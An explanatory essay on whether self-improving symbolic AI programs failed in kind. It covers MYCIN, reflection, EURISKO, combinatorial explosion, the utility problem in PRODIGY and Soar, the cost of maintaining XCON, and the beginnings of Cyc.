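# Brittleness, the knowledge acquisition bottleneck and the frame problem: were self-improving symbolic programs wrong in kind?

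## What were reflective symbolic programs, and what would make them wrong in kind?

A symbolic program applies explicit rules to explicit symbols that a person can read. Such programs were the main line of artificial intelligence research from the late 1950s to the 1980s. They proved theorems in logic, played checkers and advised doctors on infections. A few also contained descriptions of their own rules and could change those rules, and some researchers hoped that such a program would eventually improve itself with little further help from people. That did not happen, and symbolic programs also had problems with more ordinary tasks. From 1965 onward, critics argued on quite different grounds that the problems came from the type of program and that more work of the same sort would not fix them.

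Most of this research rested on an assumption that the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith spelled out in his 1982 dissertation, in a passage reprinted in Rapaport's *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis* (2004). The hypothesis is that any process that reasons intelligently about the world must contain language-like structures that represent its knowledge and beliefs. An inner process computes with those structures and responds only to their form, not their meaning. For example, if a programmer replaced the symbol for a bacterium with an arbitrary string everywhere in a medical program, the program would reason exactly as before. Some critics thought the hypothesis itself was at fault, while others accepted it and looked for the fault elsewhere.

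### Rules and the engine that applies them

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that recommended antibiotics, had the typical construction. One of its rules, number 50 in the account that Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, gives of the program, comes to this in plain English:

*If the organism is rod-shaped and gram-negative, can grow with or without oxygen, and infected the patient in hospital, then there is evidence that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae* (the family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*).

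An if-then rule like this is called a production rule. It fires when its premise is met, and the program adds the conclusion to its facts about the case. The collection of such rules is the knowledge base.

A separate component, the inference engine, selects the rules and applies them. MYCIN's engine works backward from a question. To identify an organism, it fetches every rule whose conclusion is about its identity and checks each premise. If a premise depends on something still unknown, such as the organism's family, the engine treats that as a new question and fetches the rules for it. It keeps going after a rule succeeds, because most rules supply only partial evidence, with a number for its strength (.3 for "weakly suggestive", .8 for "strongly suggestive").

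Rules can affect one another even when neither mentions the other. MYCIN's Rule 184 weakly supports identifying an organism as the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, but only while the organism's family is unknown. If Rule 50 succeeds, the family is known and Rule 184 cannot fire. Anyone who edits Rule 50 therefore also changes when Rule 184 applies, perhaps without noticing.

Davis recommends keeping the knowledge base and the engine as separate as possible. A doctor can then discuss medicine with the program without dealing with programming, and an engineer can replace the medical rules with a different set to make a program for another task. The separation is never complete, because the way the engine works strongly influences what people write in the rules. It also depends on Davis's explicit assumption that the engine and the form of the rules are already sound, so that the expert only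 has to add to the program's knowledge. Under that assumption, a wrong answer points to a missing or faulty rule, but if the assumption is wrong, there may be no rule that would help.

Many of the rules in such programs are heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing success. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982) gives a simple mathematical example: if an operation *f* takes two arguments of the same type, define *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*, *x*) and see what it does. Multiplication then yields squaring, addition yields doubling, and subtraction yields a less interesting function that is always zero.

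Lenat argues that rules of thumb work because the world is fairly regular, so an action that suited one situation will tend to suit similar ones. This holds only if the program can gather data about its subject (observability), the right action does not change abruptly between neighboring situations (continuity), and the subject changes slowly enough for a rule to stay useful after someone has found it (stability). Lenat regards this whole account as a useful fiction, often false in small ways.

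### Programs that hold a description of themselves

Rule 50 is about bacteria, so it belongs to the object level, the program's knowledge of its task domain. Knowledge about that knowledge, and about how to use it, belongs to the meta level. *Meta-Level Knowledge* (Davis and Buchanan, 1977) gives the example of a rule for patients with a pelvic abscess, under which the system uses rules whose premises mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules whose premises mention gram-positive rods. Its conclusion is about how useful other rules are likely to be, not whether they are true. The system finds those rules by reading the contents of the object-level rules, so nobody has to maintain a list by hand. There can also be rules about meta-level rules, and so on to any number of levels. Davis built this system of meta-level rules as part of TEIRESIAS, a program that helped experts correct and extend MYCIN.

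A reflective program holds a description of its own rules, data or control and can act on that description. Smith (1984), in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, compares a self-description with no connection to the running program to the talk of a drunk who lectures on the evils of drink without seeing that the lecture applies to the speaker. Smith requires three things of a reflective program: an account of itself, a causal connection that runs both ways between account and program, and a suitable vantage point. Smith illustrates these with a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. The canoeist needs an account of what they were doing at that moment, because a general description of themselves would be useless. Their conclusions must also be able to change how they paddle afterwards. While they think, they must be far enough from the action to see it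 whole and close enough to see the details.

Maes, in *Computational reflection*, uses a robot arm to explain the causal connection. If somebody pushes the arm, the coordinates stored in the controlling program change to match, and if the program changes the coordinates, the arm moves. In a reflective system, the program is connected in the same way to a description of itself. Maes concludes that this self-description is always accurate. A medical program's description of a patient has no such guarantee. But the self-description cannot contain everything about the program, because no description is complete. Some kernel of the program must also stay out of reach, since a program cannot alter every part of itself and still run.

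In practice, much early reflection was modest. Maes cites a MYCIN rule about factors that might interfere with a patient's bleeding: if it is unknown whether there are any, conclude that there are none. The premise is about what information the program has. For the rule to work, the programmers had to add special code to the engine to hold the rule back until every ordinary rule on the question had failed. So the program did reason about itself, in a sense, but at a point its programmers had chosen and coded in.

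### Better rules that find better rules

The ambition was much larger than this, and it is nearly as old as the field. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1958) proposed an "advice taker" that would hold its heuristics as sentences in a formal language, so that a person could improve the program by telling it things. Learning from experience was to come later, because McCarthy thought a program could learn something only if it could be told it. One of his requirements for a machine that could evolve human-level intelligence was that "the improving mechanism should be improvable". Existing programs fell well short of this. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, for example, adjusted the weights it gave to features of a position, but Samuel had chosen that kind of change in advance, and adjusting weights could not have led the program to a new abstract principle of the game.

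Marvin Minsky, who was to have been McCarthy's partner on the advice taker, described what might follow if someone met the requirement. In a 1966 passage reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, he wrote that a program could not improve itself substantially without at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving and some ability to recognize an improvement when it found one. Programs at the time could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once that changed, Minsky expected that "a rapid evolutionary process will begin".

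Lenat also had a more practical motive. When engineers ask experts for their rules of thumb, the experts usually deny having any or give only a small fraction of them, and this made large programs slow to build. A program that specialized in heuristics might find some of the missing rules itself. Lenat's EURISKO, the successor to the mathematical discovery program AM, therefore stored heuristics in the same format as mathematical operations. One heuristic was to create more specialized versions of anything that was occasionally useful but mostly worthless. It could apply to an operation or to another heuristic, and it once applied to itself.

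The hope, then, was that a program would find a better rule for finding rules, use it to find others, and let these take over the search. In open-ended self-improvement, each gain makes further gains possible without a person supplying the next step, so a program can improve for a while and still fall short of it. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) states a necessary condition, that the program must be able to use whatever it discovers as raw material for the same process of discovery. With *n* starting concepts and operations that combine at most *r* of them at a time, a single round can produce only on the order of *n*^*r* new definitions, which the program will eventually use up. Feeding the results back in removes this limit, but it also makes the number of possible concepts grow exponentially with the number of rounds, so the program needs good heuristics to choose among them. Haase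 recalled that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem imminent, but no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

### Errors of degree and errors of kind

A program's failure is an error of degree if more rules, a faster machine or another ten years of work would have fixed it, and an error of kind if more of the same would not have helped. An architectural diagnosis is the claim that a program's failure was an error of kind.

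The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an early and strong version of the claim in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He traced the field's optimism to a belief that intelligent activities differ only in complexity, so that a program for simple cases is a first step toward the hard ones. He held that this was false for two of four areas of intelligent activity, where significant progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". His evidence was a repeated pattern of early success followed by a stall. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation with little success. The chess program of Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

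A stall by itself, however, is weak evidence of an error of kind, because a hard problem and a slow computer could also produce one. Chess turned out to be closer to the second case. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat the world champion using massive search and an evaluation of positions that people had largely designed. A critic who alleges an error of kind needs either to explain why more additions of the same sort could not close the gap, or to give a case in which people made the additions and the gap remained.

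The main diagnoses, by date, are these:

- 1965: Dreyfus argues that human intelligence depends on ways of handling information that programs for digital computers leave out.
- 1969: John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes describe the frame problem, the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all.
- 1973: James Lighthill, reviewing the field for a British research council, blames combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in possibilities as a problem gets larger.
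- 1976: Drew McDermott attacks wishful mnemonics, program labels such as UNDERSTAND that claim more than the code does.
- 1977: Edward Feigenbaum identifies the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, the slowness and cost of getting experts' knowledge into a program by hand.
- 1983: Lenat, in *EURISKO*, reports that small mechanical edits to heuristics written as program code almost always produced useless rules, or worse.
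- From 1986: Rodney Brooks builds robots that link sensing directly to action and argues that they need no central model of the world.
- 1990: Stevan Harnad poses the symbol grounding problem: a program's symbols have meaning for its human readers, but what connects them to anything for the program?

Several of these relate to brittleness, a symptom that users of symbolic programs met constantly. A brittle program fails abruptly on cases just outside those it was built for, or after a small change to the program.

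Only some of the eight diagnoses claim that the programs were wrong in kind, and those disagree about what the error was. Feigenbaum's complaint appears to be about the effort of acquiring knowledge. McDermott's is partly about how researchers described their work. Lenat blamed the form in which AM-style programs stored heuristics, and the remedy was a new notation that was equally symbolic. Dreyfus's objection extended to the digital computer itself. A result that counts against one diagnosis may therefore not count against the others.

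### When the program is its own subject

Apart from Lenat, these critics wrote mainly about programs that worked on subjects such as chess, language or the physical world, rather than on their own rules. A diagnosis may not apply in the same way to a program that works on its own rules, and there are four possible outcomes.

The diagnosis may apply only to learning about the outside world. Lenat notes that a program of the time could propose experiments in molecular biology but could not carry them out, and so could not learn from the results. That limits the program in biology but has no bearing on whether it can time its own rules. Alternatively, the diagnosis may apply equally to a program that works on its own rules. Such a program must still search through possible edits to a rule, and nothing about the subject matter obviously makes that search shorter.

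A program that edits its own rules may also get worse. Lenat observes that keeping a useless concept for a while does much less damage than keeping a bad heuristic, because the heuristic shapes other work. A faulty rule about bacteria spoils some diagnoses, whereas a faulty rule for editing rules can spoil the rules themselves. If the program may also edit the rules it uses to recognize improvements, it can lose the ability to detect the damage.

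The diagnosis may instead *weaken*, because the program has exact access to its own code. This possibility favored the optimists. A program can record and inspect its own execution, so Lenat counted heuristics, along with mathematics and games, among the few subjects observable enough for automatic discovery. Maes's point about accuracy also supports this view.

Observability is only one of Lenat's three conditions, and the other two, continuity and stability, look less secure here. Continuity is in doubt because a small edit to a program can change its behavior completely. As a program keeps improving, what it has learned about itself may also go out of date, which weakens stability. Even exact access to code does not provide an understanding of what the code will do. EURISKO stored its own control procedure as concepts it could read and modify, so that it could make meaningful changes to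 the procedure. Lenat reports that these changes always resulted in bugs, which he attributed to an inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning.

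## Did the search grow too fast?

By 1972 the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science in Britain, was receiving so many applications for AI research that its chairman asked an outsider, James Lighthill, for his opinion of the field. Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for work on fluids, spent two months reading the literature and consulting researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) presents his survey together with comments from four other scientists, two of whom largely agreed with it. Because of the survey, much of the British academic establishment, including the council, lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

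Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, covered programs with a practical or scientific use, such as recognizing speech, translating or proving theorems. Category C covered computer models of the brain and nervous system. Lighthill thought both were worth supporting, although their results had fallen well short of expectations. Category B, "building robots", was supposed to connect the two. It included any program that imitated a human ability but served neither of the other categories' purposes, such as programs that played chess or stacked simulated blocks. Lighthill judged that Category B had failed to make the connection, and expected AI to break up into separate subjects.

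Lighthill singled out the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the disappointments. He called it "a general obstacle to the construction of a self-organising system" with a large knowledge base, because the number of ways to combine the items grows explosively as the base gets larger. This obstacle clearly applies to a program that reorganizes its own rules. Lighthill also reported that most people who had studied general problem-solving programs did not expect any system to learn or organize itself effectively on a large knowledge base before the end of the century.

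### How the numbers grow

Theorem proving was one of Lighthill's main examples. Logicians had shown that in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", every statement that follows from a set of axioms has a proof. A program that works through the possible proofs in order will therefore eventually find it. This result caused much optimism in the 1950s and early 1960s, but there are far too many possible proofs to try.

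If a program has *b* choices at each step, there are *b*^*d* sequences of *d* steps. With ten choices, a machine that can try a billion sequences can search nine steps deep. A machine 1,000 times faster can try a trillion in the same time and reach twelve steps. In general, a machine *s* times faster gains log *s* / log *b* steps, however deep it was searching before. This is why Lighthill wrote that the explosion rapidly cancels out the advantages of more computer power.

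A good heuristic can deepen a search more than a faster machine can. If it rules out seven of the ten choices at every step, a machine that could search nine steps deep can search eighteen. Pruning multiplies the depth in this way, whereas a given increase in speed only adds a fixed number of steps. The number of sequences still grows exponentially, though, and a heuristic that discards the right choice loses the solution.

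The search grows even faster for a program that edits its own rules. Suppose it has 200 rules and can make 20 small mechanical edits to each, similar to the mutations used in AM and EURISKO. That gives 4,000 single edits and 4,000³, or about 6.4 × 10¹⁰, ordered sequences of three. If the program needs one second to test each version of itself, it can try every single edit in a little over an hour, but trying every sequence of three would take about 2,000 years. Each extra edit multiplies the number of sequences by 4,000, which more than cancels the gain from a machine 1,000 times faster. That machine would need two years for the sequences of three and about 8,000 years for the sequences of four.

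The program may not need to search sequences of edits. If every useful edit brings a measurable gain by itself, the program can keep each one and look for the next, so ten improvements in a row take at most about 40,000 tests. This approach can fail when rules depend on one another, as MYCIN's Rule 184 depends on Rule 50. An edit to one rule may then help only after a matching edit to another, and a program that tests edits one at a time will reject both.

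A program that adds rules also enlarges its own search. Doubling the rules from 200 to 400 would allow eight times as many sequences of three edits. Chess programs do not have this problem, because playing better does not add legal moves.

### Who supplies the heuristics?

Lighthill knew that researchers had turned to heuristics, but he objected that the intelligence in these programs came from people. He defined a heuristic program as one that stores a large amount of human experience with the type of problem it solves. DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectra, did well because its builders had studied in great detail how the two are related. The best chess programs played at the level of an English county club player, mainly because of an evaluation function, a formula people had built from their own knowledge of the game to score positions. "The intelligence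 contribution is human", Lighthill wrote, and the computer contributed its speed and reliability.

McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, answered that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He admitted that some people had briefly expected too much of general heuristics for theorem proving.

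McCarthy also thought Lighthill was wrong to assume that the evaluation function mattered most in chess programs. The first chess programmers had assumed the same, but experiments showed that the choice of which moves to examine mattered more. Programs usually blundered because they had failed to examine a line of play, not because they had misjudged the position at the end of one. McCarthy wanted to study such questions about problem solving for their own sake, and Lighthill's three categories did not include that kind of research.

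Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at the University of Sussex, called the combinatorial explosion Lighthill's only serious argument against category B, which Sutherland renamed "basic research". He argued that heuristics express an understanding of a subject, and that it is worth finding out how to write them down and use them, whoever supplies them. He thought nobody could know yet whether heuristics could cope with a very large knowledge base, and that Lighthill's doubts were close to an act of faith. Researchers also wanted to give a program general heuristics from which it could develop specific ones for each new subject. This goal matters a good deal for self-improvement, but Sutherland conceded that he saw no solution in sight.

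Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, mostly agreed with Lighthill. One of Needham's examples of a heuristic was to travel from Cambridge to Edinburgh via London, which is usually sensible, but only because of particular facts about the country. He asked whether any principles for using heuristics apply across many subjects, and could name one, a theorem by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael. They proved that a search using an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal is certain to find a shortest route if the estimate is never too high. Needham doubted there was much more of this kind to find.

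Donald Michie, the founder of the AI group at Edinburgh, was more hopeful. He complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading American researchers for their opinions, and gave a longer list of general methods. One was alpha-beta pruning, in which a chess program stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already considered. Pruning does not change the move the program chooses at a given depth. In the best case, the program examines roughly the square root of the number of positions it would otherwise have to examine, so it can search twice as deep with the same amount of computation. To get close to the best case, however, the program has to look at good moves first, which requires some knowledge of chess.

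Christopher Longuet-Higgins, also at Edinburgh, accepted most of Lighthill's criticism of AI as a technology but valued it as a way to build precise theories of the mind. He suspected that people use the same general skill to discover a theorem, plan a strategy in chess and read an aunt's handwriting. In each case a person instantly brings together a wide range of knowledge. If this skill exists, it presumably spares people most of the search, and no program of the time had it.

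Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, fitted Lighthill's description of a chess program quite well. So a program can perform extremely well with heuristics borrowed from people. Relying on them is a more serious limitation for a program meant to keep improving without a person to supply the next step.

### Can a program learn to search less?

In the 1980s researchers built programs that learned heuristics from their own attempts to solve problems. One of them, Carnegie Mellon's PRODIGY, used a method called explanation-based learning. After an attempt, it picked out a decision and used its description of the task to prove why that decision had succeeded or failed. It kept only the conditions that the proof needed and turned them into a control rule, which told it which choices to select, reject or prefer in future. In a world of toy blocks, such a program might prove that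 it cannot lift a block with another block on top, whatever color the blocks are. It would then reject that move in all similar cases. TEIRESIAS also used rules to prune its search, but people wrote them.

Control rules have a cost, because the program must check whether they apply before it can benefit from them. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, stated the condition that a useful rule must meet: over time, its benefits must outweigh the cost of all this checking. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, then measured whether PRODIGY's rules met it. The value of a rule is:

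*utility = (average savings × frequency of use) − average matching cost*

Suppose a rule saves 50 milliseconds each time it applies, but applies in only 2 percent of the cases in which the program checks it. The average saving per check is 1 millisecond. If each check takes 3 milliseconds, the rule's utility is −2 milliseconds, and the program would be faster without it. If the rule applied in 10 percent of cases, its utility would be +2 milliseconds. Learning a correct rule can therefore make a program slower, which is known as the utility problem.

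PRODIGY dealt with the problem by estimating the utility of its rules as it worked and discarding those that took more time than they saved. Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, describes the experiments in Minton's book about the system. They covered several hundred problems in stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. PRODIGY first learned rules from training problems, then spent a period only evaluating them, and finally attempted test problems of increasing difficulty. It typically kept about 20 percent of the rules it had generated. With these it solved problems two to three times faster than before, nearly as fast as with rules that people had written. Most of the useful rules came from choices that had failed or from goals that had interfered with each other.

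This is real self-improvement, but it is small compared with the growth of the search. If the speedup is a fixed factor of three, a search with ten choices per step can go less than half a step deeper in the same time. Rules that cut the number of choices should do better, and their advantage should grow with the size of the problem. Zito-Wolf looked for this pattern in Minton's results and found no clear evidence of it, perhaps because the problems came from simple miniature worlds.

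PRODIGY also depended on people more than the results might suggest. Its rules were too long and slow until it simplified them, partly with subject-specific transformations, and the experiments showed that this step was essential. The order of the training problems also mattered, so Minton arranged them from easy to hard.

The method is also limited by its use of proofs. PRODIGY had a description of its own problem-solving as well as of its task, and Zito-Wolf notes that its problem-solving was a good subject for it, since people had designed the problem-solver and could describe it exactly. But every rule PRODIGY learned already followed from those descriptions, so it could make better use of what it had but could not discover a new regularity in the world or a new way of representing a problem. That rules out much of what Lenat had hoped to get from programs that discover heuristics.

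Oren Etzioni, one of Minton's collaborators, explained in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* that the learning helps on some kinds of problem and not on others because it depends on finding explanations that are not recursive, meaning that they do not contain smaller versions of themselves. For example, an explanation of how to take apart a tower of five blocks may involve taking apart a tower of four, and so on, and a rule learned from it may cover only towers of five. His theory also predicted that in some cases a program called STATIC could match PRODIGY just by analyzing the problem description in advance.

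### Rules that are slow to check

The utility problem was more severe in Soar, a system that Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom intended as a basis for general intelligence. Soar's only learning mechanism was chunking. When Soar could not determine what to do next, it set a subgoal to work it out. Once it had a result, it traced back through the rules that had fired to find which of the initial facts the result depended on. It then created a new production rule, called a chunk, with those facts as the premise and the result as the conclusion. If facts C, D, E and F led to J through several intermediate steps, the chunk was "if C, D, E and F, then J", and Soar could go straight to J the next time.

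Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, compared Soar's performance before and after chunking on eight tasks. In the table, an overall speedup below 1 means Soar spent more time matching its rules after learning than before.

| Task | Chunks learned | Reduction in number of actions | Increase in time per action | Overall speedup |
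|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic square | 5 | 6.59× | 25× | 0.25 |
| Two queens | 3 | 5.21× | 17× | 0.32 |
| Grid | 14 | 13.54× | 17× | 0.85 |
| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 6.53× | 6.7× | 0.99 |
| Farmer | 14 | 11.09× | 2.2× | 5.04 |
| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 6.20× | 1.2× | 5.16 |
| Water jug | 11 | 9.13× | 1.8× | 5.22 |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.59× | 1.1× | 10.27 |

Chunking greatly reduced the number of actions in every task, and four tasks ran at least five times faster overall. The other four ran no faster or became slower. On the magic square, Soar learned only five chunks and then needed less than a sixth as many actions. But each action took about 25 times as long, so the total time quadrupled.

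This happens because Soar checks a rule by looking for every combination of facts that satisfies the premise, and it cannot use heuristics to skip any of them. For example, a chunk might test for a path of ten links through a network where each point leads to three others. Soar would then have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, paths to check from a single starting point. It may have found the original path with good guidance and very little search, but it cannot use that guidance when it checks the chunk, so testing a single rule can require the exhaustive search that the guidance had avoided.

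Rules that people write can be slow to check for the same reason, but a programmer can notice the problem and fix it. Tambe and colleagues did this for the eight-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 frame, by changing the puzzle's description to record directly whether each tile was in its place. This cut the average premise from 34 conditions to 22, and the increase in time per action from nearly sevenfold to fourfold. Soar could not have made such a repair itself, because it could not read its own rules, and chunking could add rules but not change or delete them. PRODIGY could at least delete a rule that took more time to check than it saved.

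Tambe and colleagues therefore proposed restricting the language in which people describe tasks to Soar, so that it could form only chunks that take little work to match. This would guarantee that the work of matching a chunk grew linearly rather than exponentially, but people would have to describe some tasks less conveniently. Slow chunks were also fairly rare. Of the several dozen tasks in the project's history, only the four in the table had shown the problem.

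A program can also slow down because it has learned too many rules, even if each one is quick to match. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* treats this as a separate problem and credits Robert Doorenbos with solving most of it in the early 1990s. A system that shared work between rules and skipped irrelevant ones could learn more than a million rules, with matching time growing more slowly than the number of rules. Better engineering was enough here, so this part of the utility problem was an error of degree. How to handle individual rules that are slow to match remained an open question.

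The utility problem affects self-improving programs more than others, because they add rules without a programmer to check how much time each one takes. Their one advantage is that they can time their own rules and keep only those that save time overall. In these experiments, PRODIGY and Soar became faster at particular kinds of problem, but neither showed open-ended self-improvement. There was no sign that one round of learning made the next more productive.

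Theorem proving has gone much better than Lighthill expected. By 2026, neural networks that had learned from existing mathematics and from practice were finding proofs for problems that had been open for decades, and computers could check some of these proofs line by line. The number of possible proofs is as large as it was in 1973, so the combinatorial explosion did not rule out machine search in general. But these systems get their guidance from training, not from explicit rules, so their success does not show that a symbolic program could have found the guidance it needed by editing its own rules.

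## Could enough knowledge be written in by hand?

Lighthill had complained that people supplied the intelligence in programs like DENDRAL. Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's builders at Stanford, recommended the same practice. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he argued that a program's power comes mainly from what it knows about its subject, and much less from its method of reasoning, so builders should improve a program by giving it more knowledge. He called this work knowledge engineering, a term he took from Donald Michie. People who complained of a knowledge acquisition bottleneck meant that this work was slow.

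If writing knowledge in by hand is only slow, self-improving symbolic programs were wrong in degree. The bottleneck would limit self-improvement more seriously if a program needed a huge amount of handwritten knowledge before it could learn much by itself. After working on AM and EURISKO, Lenat came to believe that programs did need this much, and he spent the rest of his career trying to supply it.

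### Interviewing the expert

A knowledge engineer, someone who understood the program and had learned something of the subject, usually worked with a single expert. They first settled what kinds of things the program would deal with and what it could record about them. Buchanan (1981) reports in *Research on Expert Systems* that MYCIN needed about a dozen types of object and 200 attributes for meningitis. The expert then talked through cases, and the engineer turned the explanations into rules. They ran the program on more cases, and when the expert disagreed with an answer, they looked for the wrong or missing rule, corrected or added it, and tried again.

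Researchers had learned painfully from DENDRAL that they could not write in all the knowledge at once. Michie estimated that the knowledge base of one of his systems grew by about two rules a week, after people had corrected the errors. At that rate, 1,000 rules would take almost ten years. MYCIN's builders were somewhat faster, writing about 450 rules in two years. INTERNIST, a program for internal medicine, covered about 500 diseases, but this took a specialist, Jack Myers, more than ten years of full-time work, with help from colleagues and students.

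Adding more experts did not solve the problem. Their contributions could conflict in ways too subtle for the program or the engineer to notice. Buchanan reports that one expert therefore had to oversee everything that went in. In some subjects no single person knew enough to do that. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes a Xerox project on the mechanisms that move paper through copiers. Some engineers could produce plausible designs but not work out whether those designs would perform properly, while others mostly analyzed their colleagues' designs. Experts in many fields also have trouble stating what they know.

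An obvious remedy was to have the program interview the expert directly, as TEIRESIAS did. Several groups had tried this by 1981, and Buchanan found that it succeeded only when the program already contained a framework to build on. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a retrospective on the doctoral research Tom Gruber did later in the decade, describes a program with a similar requirement. It watched experts handle a case and asked them to justify their decisions. In one experiment, it was supposed to learn a heart surgeon's strategy for ordering tests and treatments, but it needed a fair amount of knowledge about diagnosis before it could even present the case in a form the surgeon could work on.

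### Cholera and tetracycline

MYCIN performed about as well as specialists working under the same conditions, but it could give terrible advice outside its subject. McCarthy (1984) reports in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that when a user told MYCIN a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before the two weeks were over, because cholera causes severe diarrhea, which needs treatment first.

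McCarthy called such programs brittle, meaning they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not detect their own limits. MYCIN had rules about bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but it could not represent illness or death, so it could not assess whether a patient would live long enough to benefit from a prescription. A missing rule about diarrhea was only part of the problem, because even a person who had never heard of cholera would know that treatment cannot help a patient who has died.

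At other times MYCIN's limits were obvious. Doctors identified the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and if a user typed its name, MYCIN printed "unrecognized response". This was inconvenient but fairly safe, because the doctor knew the program could not help. The cholera answer was more dangerous because it looked like any other recommendation.

McCarthy also noticed an obstacle to self-improvement. MYCIN asked many questions about the current patient, but patients were not objects that its rules could range over, and it never compared one patient's infection with another's. Making it learn from its cases would therefore have been difficult. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of the same lecture, McCarthy adds that MYCIN and most other expert systems applied general rules to particular cases and never inferred general statements. A new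 rule is itself a general statement, so such a program could not produce one in its ordinary operation, however many cases it handled.

McCarthy's remedy was to represent common sense formally, which he admitted had proved very difficult. He did not think every program needed it. Chess programs had none, and he was unsure whether MYCIN needed it, because the doctor was supposed to supply it. A program meant to improve without a person's help has no one to supply it.

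### The cost of keeping XCON up to date

The best-known commercial expert system of the period was Digital Equipment Corporation's XCON, originally named R1. It checked customers' orders for computers, added missing parts and worked out where everything went in the cabinets. A typical VAX-11 computer had about 90 components. Three earlier attempts to automate the job had failed, at least partly because conventional programs were hard to understand and change. John McDermott and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon then tried production rules, which worked well. XCON eventually configured more than 97 percent of VAX-11 orders, according to Bobrow and colleagues, who considered it a success for the company.

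XCON also needed constant work. The version that Digital received in 1980 had about 750 rules. *R1 And Beyond*, an account by Polit, a Digital employee, describes how the company formed a maintenance group mostly of engineers without AI expertise, none of whom knew the language the rules were written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. By then XCON had 1,000 rules, and it soon had 2,500. Digital later set up a training program with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship to train enough people for this kind of work. So there was a shortage of knowledge engineers as well as of experts' time.

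Bobrow and colleagues break down 2,500 rules that people added to the original XCON system. About half refined its existing knowledge or improved its output. Another 35 percent dealt with new types of computer, and the remaining 15 percent extended the task itself, for example to laying out cables. XCON could therefore grow well beyond its first domain, but people had to write each extension. Bobrow and colleagues also report that the system grew from 700 to about 3,500 rules with more than 50 person-years of effort. That is roughly one additional rule per person per week, though the effort also produced other improvements.

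By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and its staff had to revise about half of them every year because new products kept making old rules obsolete. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that its performance was still satisfactory but that it was getting harder to change.

A simple calculation shows why this sort of growth slows down. Suppose that *p* people can each write or revise *w* rules a year, and that a fraction *c* of all rules goes out of date every year. They can keep at most

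*N* = *pw* / *c*

rules current. If *w* is 56, as XCON's early growth suggests, and *c* is one half, each person can look after 112 rules, and 6,200 rules would need about 55 people. The true number was probably lower, because revising a rule should take less work than writing one. But the ceiling rises only in proportion to the staff. And if interactions between rules make each revision slower as the system grows, *w* falls and the ceiling comes down.

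Better notation helped somewhat. Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and rewrote XCON in it to make changes easier. AT&T went further with PROSE, which configured telephone equipment. It stored most of its knowledge as product descriptions, in a deliberately simple language that let the computer detect many contradictions automatically. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), who developed PROSE, reported in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that product experts could follow these descriptions with a little help, and that the automatic checks made maintenance easier. The comparison with XCON is reasonable because some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's. PROSE's results suggest that some of XCON's trouble came from the way its rules were written and could be fixed within symbolic programming, though people still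 had to find out about each new product and enter it.

In *Tiger in a Cage*, Feigenbaum (1993) was still enthusiastic about what expert systems could do for companies, but puzzled that they were spreading so slowly. He asked whether the technology had some fundamental flaw that did not show in the best examples. *Knowledge Acquisition* gives the knowledge acquisition bottleneck as the main reason for the slow spread, and notes that businesses chose relational databases instead. These tables of facts cannot reason, but they are much easier to build and maintain.

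### Cyc

Lenat thought that programs' lack of common sense caused both the bottleneck and brittleness. In 1984 he began to build Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. He set out the plan with Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd in *CYC* (1985). The team would choose about 400 varied articles from a one-volume encyclopedia and write down their contents in a formal language. More importantly, they would write down what a reader must already know to understand the articles, such as that people die only once. They expected later entries to be easier, because a person could copy a similar entry and change the details.

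When a specialized program reached the limits of its expertise, it was supposed to fall back on this more general knowledge or look for an analogy in another subject. In the cholera case, it might reason from the facts that a drug takes time to work, that the patient is losing fluid quickly and that a dead patient cannot recover. Unlike computer parts, common sense also hardly changes. If only one percent of entries go out of date each year, the ceiling in the calculation above is fifty times higher than for XCON.

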